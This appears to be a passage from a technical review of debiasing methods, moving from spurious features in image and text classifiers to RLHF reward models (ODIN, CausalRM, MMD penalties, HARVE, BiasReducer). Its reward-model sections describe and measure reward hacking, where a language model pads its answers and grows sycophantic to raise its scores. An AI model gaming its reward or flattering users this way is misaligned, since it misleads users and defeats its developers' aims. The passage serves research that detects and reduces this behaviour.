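Deng and colleagues ran such methods in one codebase and report these worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs:

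| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0% | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.8% | 81.1% | 56.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.3% | 80.6% | 78.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.8% | 86.3% | 74.1% |

The UrbanCars column comes from checkpoints chosen by average accuracy, which may understate how well some methods perform. On Waterbirds, ordinary training now reaches 79.0%, up from 60.0% in 2019, and last-layer retraining adds another 12 points, which leaves little room for a bias head to improve the result. In the MAVias comparison, MAVias and last-layer retraining differed by less than one point.

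Another useful control is to train the auxiliary head to predict random labels, as Orgad and Belinkov did with BLIND. With DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, the gap in the sentiment task was 0.270 after ordinary training, 0.253 with random labels and 0.243 with the real method. More than half of the apparent improvement occurred without any information about which examples were easy, although only the real method's reduction was statistically significant.

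#### Three methods side by side

Ravuru and Srivastava compared last-layer retraining with product of experts and LEACE, using the patterns their tests had confirmed. The ranking depended on the task. On sentence pairs, product of experts gave BERT the largest gain on HANS, while last-layer retraining lowered the MNLI score by 3.4 points without improving robustness. They suggest that a new linear head cannot correct for syntactic patterns spread across three classes.

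On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, last-layer retraining was clearly best. The spurious features are mostly mentions of groups such as Muslims or women, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of eight identities and two labels.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 55.7% ± 0.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.8% ± 1.9 | 72.1% ± 0.3 |
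| Product of experts | 66.0% ± 1.0 | 64.9% ± 1.6 |
| Product with group weights | 64.7% ± 1.0 | 61.8% ± 0.3 |
| LEACE | 65.4% ± 0.9 | 64.6% ± 0.9 |

The group-weighted version of the product, which gives more weight to rare combinations of label and pattern, was the best method on HANS but the worst of these four remedies on CivilComments with either network. For BERT, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%. It also needs the least compute of the four, so it is a sensible first attempt whenever balanced data is available, but the HANS result shows that it can't replace the others on every dataset.

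When the bias-only model used ten words chosen by simple statistics, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose to 69.3%, higher than with the confirmed patterns. All ten words were insults, which are plainly relevant to toxicity, and none named an identity. As with He and colleagues' hypothesis-only model, the benefit of the product does not seem to depend on modelling the right shortcut.

#### Two biases at once

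Mertia and colleagues tested methods that change the features of a frozen CLIP model, the kind MAVias uses to encode its tags. These methods resemble projection, but they take the direction to remove from a text description of the bias instead of a trained head. RoboShot, PRISM and the simpler PRISM-mini get that description from a language model, while FairerCLIP requires a person to name the bias. The table shows worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars images where both background and object conflict with the car. The middle column gives results for a new linear head trained on the changed features, and the last column gives results from comparing each image with a text description of each class, without training a head.

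| Method | New linear head | Comparison with class descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| RoboShot | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| PRISM | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PRISM, true biases named | 17.7% | 30.6% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| PRISM-mini, true biases named | 21.0% | 9.7% |
| FairerCLIP | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 81.2% | 81.2% |

With a linear head, every existing method did worse than no debiasing. Naming the true biases helped PRISM and PRISM-mini but still left them below 38.7%. Without a trained head, most of the methods improved on the starting point, and FairerCLIP did so by a wide margin, so whether FairerCLIP helps depends on how the features are used.

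Mertia and colleagues offer two explanations. The text directions for the two biases overlap (their cosine similarity is 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other, and removing several directions may also delete information about the car. Lost information alone would push a two-class classifier towards 50%, not 3%, so the new head must still have relied on the surroundings, which its skewed training data rewarded. It probably relied on them more than before because less information about the car was left.

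Having two biases cannot be the whole explanation. On Waterbirds, which has only one, the same four methods scored between 60.9% and 70.6% with a linear head, below the 73.7% scored with untouched features. On two other datasets, PRISM beat the untouched features by up to 11 points.

The method in the last row is their own. It finds images of different classes that the frozen model places close together, which usually share a background or object, and learns a linear map that pushes them apart. Its lead is large, but it still lacks independent tests, and their main comparison doesn't include a head trained on balanced data. That baseline would be worth adding, since last-layer retraining raised Deng and colleagues' UrbanCars score from 56.7% to 78.1%, though with a different encoder and slightly different groups.

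## Applying bias heads to reward models

A reward model is a network that scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model. They first collect comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with one linear layer on top. It gives every answer a score $r$, and training lowers

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

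where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The difference between the two scores is thus the log-odds that the first answer wins. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

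Known spurious features of reward models include length, formatting, a confident tone and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right).

### Why shortcuts do more damage here

A reward model scores answers from a language model that is being trained to produce whatever scores highest, whereas nobody selects bird photographs to exploit a bird classifier's weaknesses. If extra words raise the score slightly, the language model learns to write longer answers until adding more words no longer improves the training objective. Length and quality may have been correlated in the human comparisons, but this optimisation, which researchers call reward hacking, breaks that link.

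*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. PPO with an ordinary reward model increased the average answer length from 142 to 341 tokens, while overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) rose only from 22.8 to 24.1. In another test, where users disagreed with correct answers, the sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% to 67.6%.

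A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reveal such problems. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary reward model with InfoRM, which passes the representation through a narrow bottleneck. On pairs of maths solutions, the ordinary model chose correctly 67.9% of the time and InfoRM 66.1%. After PPO, the language model trained with the ordinary scores solved 67.8% of the problems, while the one trained with InfoRM solved 48.0% and often no longer put its final answer in the required box.

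### A length-biased partner for the main scorer

In *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the product of experts to length. They paired the main scorer with a smaller one meant to capture length bias, and perturbed the smaller one's input to hide the meaning of the text. With two answers, A and B, multiplying the experts' probabilities amounts to adding their score differences:

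$$\hat P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big([r_{\text{main}}(A) - r_{\text{main}}(B)] + [r_{\text{bias}}(A) - r_{\text{bias}}(B)]\big).$$

In the simplest version, the biased scorer's only input would be which answer is longer. If people preferred the longer answer in 65% of comparisons, a calibrated biased scorer would give it log-odds of 0.62, and favouring length in the main scorer would not reduce the training loss on average. The class frequencies that complicated Waterbirds are not a problem here because the order of the two answers is arbitrary, so the preferred answer can appear in each position half the time.

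### ODIN's quality and length heads

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains both scorers together, as two linear heads on one representation. Write $r_Q = w_Q\cdot h$ for the quality head's score, $r_L = w_L\cdot h$ for the length head's score and $\ell$ for the answer's length. The loss has three parts:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r_Q(y_w)+r_L(y_w)-r_Q(y_l)-r_L(y_l)\big) + \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\big) + \lambda_O\,|w_Q\cdot w_L| .$$

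The first term fits the sum of the two scores to the human choices. In the second term, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, so this term trains the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to rise with it. The last term pushes the two heads' weight vectors to be perpendicular. Developers discard the length head before training the language model.

Take a concise answer and a padded one to the same question, and suppose the annotator preferred the padded one:

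| Answer | Quality score | Length score | Sum, for training | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, 60 words | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Padded, 180 words | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

In training, the padded answer scores 0.7 higher than the concise one, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.67. In use, the concise answer scores 0.5 higher. The correlation terms also remove the ambiguity of other joint methods, in which either part could learn the shortcut. However, zero correlation rules out only a linear trend, so a quality head could still score medium-length answers higher than both short and long ones.

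Beigi and colleagues trained language models with ODIN as a baseline for their own method, which adds an "auditor". This is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal representation and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is good and not merely exploiting the reward. It learns by competing with a language model that searches for exploits, and the reward then becomes $r \cdot A^\gamma$. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

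| Measure | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | Drift penalty | ODIN | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 192 | 157 |
| ROUGE-L | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| Rate of sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 48.4% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness in that test | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 78.6 |

ODIN shortened the answers by 44% compared with ordinary PPO without lowering ROUGE-L, and results were similar with two other language models. In the sycophancy test, it also lowered helpfulness by 12 points on this model and by 13 to 14 on the others. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, so they may understate how well ODIN can perform.

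### An adversary for the annotator's objective

The spurious feature can also be a fact about the person who made the comparison. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and prefer such answers. If people write their own prompts, their expertise affects both the text and their judgement of it, so a reward model can't separate the value of jargon from the preferences of the people who received it.

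The adversarial multi-objective reward model has a bias head that predicts the objective behind a comparison from the latent vector. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make this prediction fail. This is meant to produce a representation that works for new combinations of prompt and objective, such as a layperson asking a specialist question.

When objective and topic are correlated, hiding the objective may also hide the topic, which a good scorer needs to know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that features of the prompt rarely have a purely additive effect on the reward. For instance, the best length for a summary is shorter than the best length for creative writing.

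### CausalRM's two latent vectors

CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature. It turns the representation $h$ into two random vectors, $z^c$ with 128 numbers for causal factors and $z^{nc}$ with 512 numbers for everything else. The reward head reads only $z^c$. An adversarial head tries to predict the human choice from $z^{nc}$, and a decoder tries to reconstruct $h$ from both vectors. With $R$ for the gradient reversal layer, the program minimises

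$$L_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + 0.05\,L_{\text{pref}}\big(R(z^{nc})\big) + 0.001\,\big(L_{\text{rec}} + \mathrm{KL}_c + \mathrm{KL}_{nc}\big).$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared reconstruction error. The two KL terms keep each vector's distribution close to a standard normal, which limits how much information the vector can carry.

CausalRM's adversary removes information about the label from $z^{nc}$, the part of the representation that the reward head ignores, whereas the adversaries in earlier sections removed the spurious feature from the part the main classifier used. Length predicts the human choice in training, so the reversed gradient will push length information out of $z^{nc}$. The reconstruction term then encourages the encoder to store that information in $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee invariance to length, and the claim that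 CausalRM ignores length rests on experiments.

Yang and colleagues' experiments are encouraging. They sorted preferred maths solutions by length and measured how much the average normalised score varied between the length groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.13 without the adversary. Removing the adversary also lowered accuracy on pairs from familiar datasets from 70.1% to 67.0%, slightly below the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. CausalRM's scores were still sensitive to the final answer, and changing it moved them more than it moved any baseline's.

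Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in dialogue data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. On test data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, the ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. They call this sycophantic bias, but the phrase doesn't express agreement with any opinion, so the experiment tests whether a reward model learns to favor a stock phrase.

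After PPO, the language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of familiar maths problems and 89.6% of those from other datasets. The figures were 67.8% and 83.1% with the ordinary reward model, and 72.5% and 88.5% with GoalRM, an earlier method that trains the representation to distinguish good answers from bad ones. GoalRM achieved most of the gain without splitting the representation. For dialogue, another language model judged the answers. On familiar prompts, it preferred those of the CausalRM-trained model in 54.8% of comparisons and those of the model trained with the ordinary reward model in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. The judge may itself favour long answers, so these win rates don't show that the answers became less padded.

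### When the longer answer is better

Length is less clearly spurious than the background of a bird photograph. Annotators often prefer a longer answer because it covers more, so a method that removes everything related to length will also remove some of the reward for coverage.

As an example, measure an answer's useful content $c$ and its length $\ell$ in standard deviations from the average, and let their correlation be 0.6. Suppose people care only about content. An ordinary reward model that learned $r = c$ would have no length bias at all, but ODIN would not allow its quality head to learn this score, because it correlates with length. The two heads can instead learn

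$$r_Q = c - 0.6\,\ell, \qquad r_L = 0.6\,\ell .$$

Their sum is still $c$, so they fit the human choices equally well, and the correlation term is at its minimum. But once the length head is gone, the remaining score penalises length:

| Change to the answer | Change in value to people | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|
| More content (1 s.d.), same length | +1 | +1 |
| More content (1 s.d.), longer by 1 s.d. | +1 | +0.4 |
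| More content (1 s.d.), longer by 2 s.d. | +1 | −0.2 |
| Same content, longer by 1 s.d. | 0 | −0.6 |

In the third row, the better answer gets the lower score. A language model trained on this score would learn to leave out useful material whenever it takes many words. The product of experts has the same problem, because the score based only on length includes the value of the content that usually comes with length, and the main scorer learns to subtract that value.

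Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) state this restriction explicitly in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. Their method keeps the largest set of latent factors that are independent of the spurious feature. They prove that these factors can be recovered under their assumptions, but the set excludes thoroughness if it depends on length. When nobody has labelled the spurious feature, their method keeps what all the annotators' judgements have in common, which works only if no spurious preference is universal. If every annotator likes long answers for their own sake, the method will treat length as a real part of quality.

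A useful check is to vary length and content separately, by padding an answer without adding information and then by replacing a correct statement with a wrong one of the same length. A good reward model's score should barely change with the padding but drop clearly with the error. Because the right length depends on the task, the check should include tasks that need long answers and tasks that need short ones.

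### Penalising statistical dependence

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use no second head. They sort answers into $M$ groups by the spurious feature, such as ranges of length, and add a penalty for differences between the groups' score distributions:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) finds, within a chosen family of smooth functions of the score, the one whose average differs most between two groups, and squares that difference. It can therefore detect differences in spread or shape that a correlation would miss. The marginal version compares the two groups across all answers, while the conditional version compares them separately among preferred answers and among rejected answers.

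For sycophancy, they wrote prompts in which a user suggests an answer and expresses doubt. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred reply with a probability of 80% and to the rejected one otherwise. After PPO, they drew 50 replies to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which every reply contained the phrase:

| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 replies |
|---|---|
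| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The conditional penalty's advantage fits Veitch and colleagues' theory, because the label for which reply was better came first, and the researchers used it to decide where to place the phrase.

However, the design is a weak test of sycophancy because the answer the user suggests is always correct. "Yes, you are right" is therefore true, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would agree with a false claim. The measure is also strict, since a prompt with the phrase in 49 of 50 replies doesn't count.

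For length, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on the Alpaca dataset and plotted win rates against the pre-PPO model. Both penalties did better than an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty. When they ranked 50 answers per prompt, stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking. This is the intended direction, but the trend alone can't show how strong the penalty must be before the model starts to penalise useful length.

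The choice between the two penalties had large and inconsistent effects on film and product reviews, where the label was the sentiment and the spurious feature was a topic. The table gives average accuracy after PPO on reviews that mention the topic, over three topics per dataset:

| Reviews | Ordinary | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
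| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

On IMDB, the conditional penalty reduced the classifier's accuracy to near chance, so the classifier had evidently lost information about sentiment as well as topic. The ordinary scores are also low for deciding whether a review is positive, and part of the improvement elsewhere may come from more stable training.

### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining a large reward model for every new shortcut takes a lot of compute. If the score is linear in the last representation, $r = w\cdot h$, one can change only the vector $w$ instead.

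#### HARVE

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, start from pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one that looks similar but contains a planted flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. They select the pairs on which the reward model prefers the hacked answer. For each kind of flaw, they average the difference between the two representations and scale the result to unit length. With $P$ for the projection onto the space spanned by these directions, the new weights are

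$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w .$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as projecting the directions out of $h$ before the reward head. The two answers in the average selected pair of each kind then get the same reward. The good answer wins only if $\alpha$ is larger, and Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight reward models. If $w = (1,\ 0.5)$ and the second coordinate is the hacking direction, an $\alpha$ of 2.5 gives $(1,\ -0.75)$. Increasing that coordinate now lowers the reward by more than it used to raise it. This helps when the direction captures only flaws but does harm when it includes real quality.

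Their benchmark has 1,203 pairs, 784 of them in a professional part covering law, policy and compliance. Hacked answers in that part are on average only 1% longer than good ones, so the results are weak evidence about length bias. The table shows how often, on average, the eight reward models preferred the good answer. RM-Bench Hard is a separate benchmark covering chat, code, maths and safety.

| Reward model | Kinds of flaw chosen for editing | Other kinds | RM-Bench Hard |
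|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on similar pairs | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

The averages, calculated from the paper's results for each model, show a gain of 24 points on the chosen flaws, but Liu and colleagues report 21.1 in the text. They also write that performance on the other kinds improved for every model, but it fell for three of the eight, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Half of the average gain on RM-Bench comes from one model, and Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench into account when they chose $\alpha$, so that column is somewhat optimistic. Edits can also lower accuracy in one domain while raising it in another. One 3-billion-parameter model rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths.

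They did not train a language model with the edited scores. This is a serious gap, because optimisation might find other directions that the edit did not change.

#### BiasReducer

HARVE requires examples of each flaw in advance and applies the same edit everywhere. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) prepare a set of edits and choose among them for each new dataset. They train a small encoder-decoder on the reward model's representations and assign one of its coordinates to each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. They train the length coordinate on natural differences between answers, and use rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer to set its direction.

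For attribute $a$, the edit subtracts from $w$ a multiple of $w$'s component along $C_a$, the covariance between the representation and the attribute's coordinate. The method picks the multiple that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on validation comparisons by more than a set amount. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes in two ways, by how strongly they covary with the scores and by how much each edit would change the scores. Neither ranking requires human preferences for that dataset.

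The covariance comes from ordinary answers, where length and content are correlated. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the direction for length would therefore include some content, even if the coordinate tracked length perfectly. The limit on lost accuracy should catch the worst cases, but if the validation set has the usual link between length and quality, removing a pure shortcut would also lower accuracy.

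Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on a set of human comparisons chosen because style conflicts with preference. Average accuracy on that last set rose from 33% to 51%, so the edited models no longer favoured the wrong answer but were still close to chance. The better of two fine-tuning baselines gained 4.2 points on RM-Bench Hard.

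Liu and colleagues then used one edited reward model to select among several answers and to train two small language models. They report less verbosity and less sycophancy at similar quality, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. These results are better evidence for practical use than benchmark accuracy alone, but they cover only one of the five reward models.

### Comparing the designs directly

Yang and colleagues tested ODIN, the MMD penalty and CausalRM on the same data. "New" means datasets other than those used for training, and the length column gives the standard deviation of average scores across length groups:

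| Reward model | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Variation with length | Planted phrase, familiar | Planted phrase, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | – | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 0.14 | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 0.12 | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 0.09 | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 0.03 | 70.6% | 61.2% |

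CausalRM has the best result in every column, even though ODIN and the MMD penalty were given the spurious feature. On the planted phrase, those two scored within 0.6 points of InfoRM, which was not given the feature. As with He and colleagues' hypothesis-only model, much of the benefit may come from a general effect of the training method.

ODIN's weak result on length may have a simpler cause. Its loss trains the length head to score longer answers higher, but in this maths data the baseline reward models scored longer solutions lower. If Yang and colleagues kept that loss unchanged, the length head could not easily absorb a bias against length. Anyone who adapts ODIN should first check whether the spurious feature raises or lowers the reward.

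The comparison covers only the reward models' scores. Yang and colleagues trained language models with only CausalRM, GoalRM, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model, so their PPO results don't rank CausalRM against ODIN or the MMD penalty. HARVE and BiasReducer have been compared with fine-tuned reward models, but those comparisons don't show whether editing a finished model works as well as training one with a bias head.
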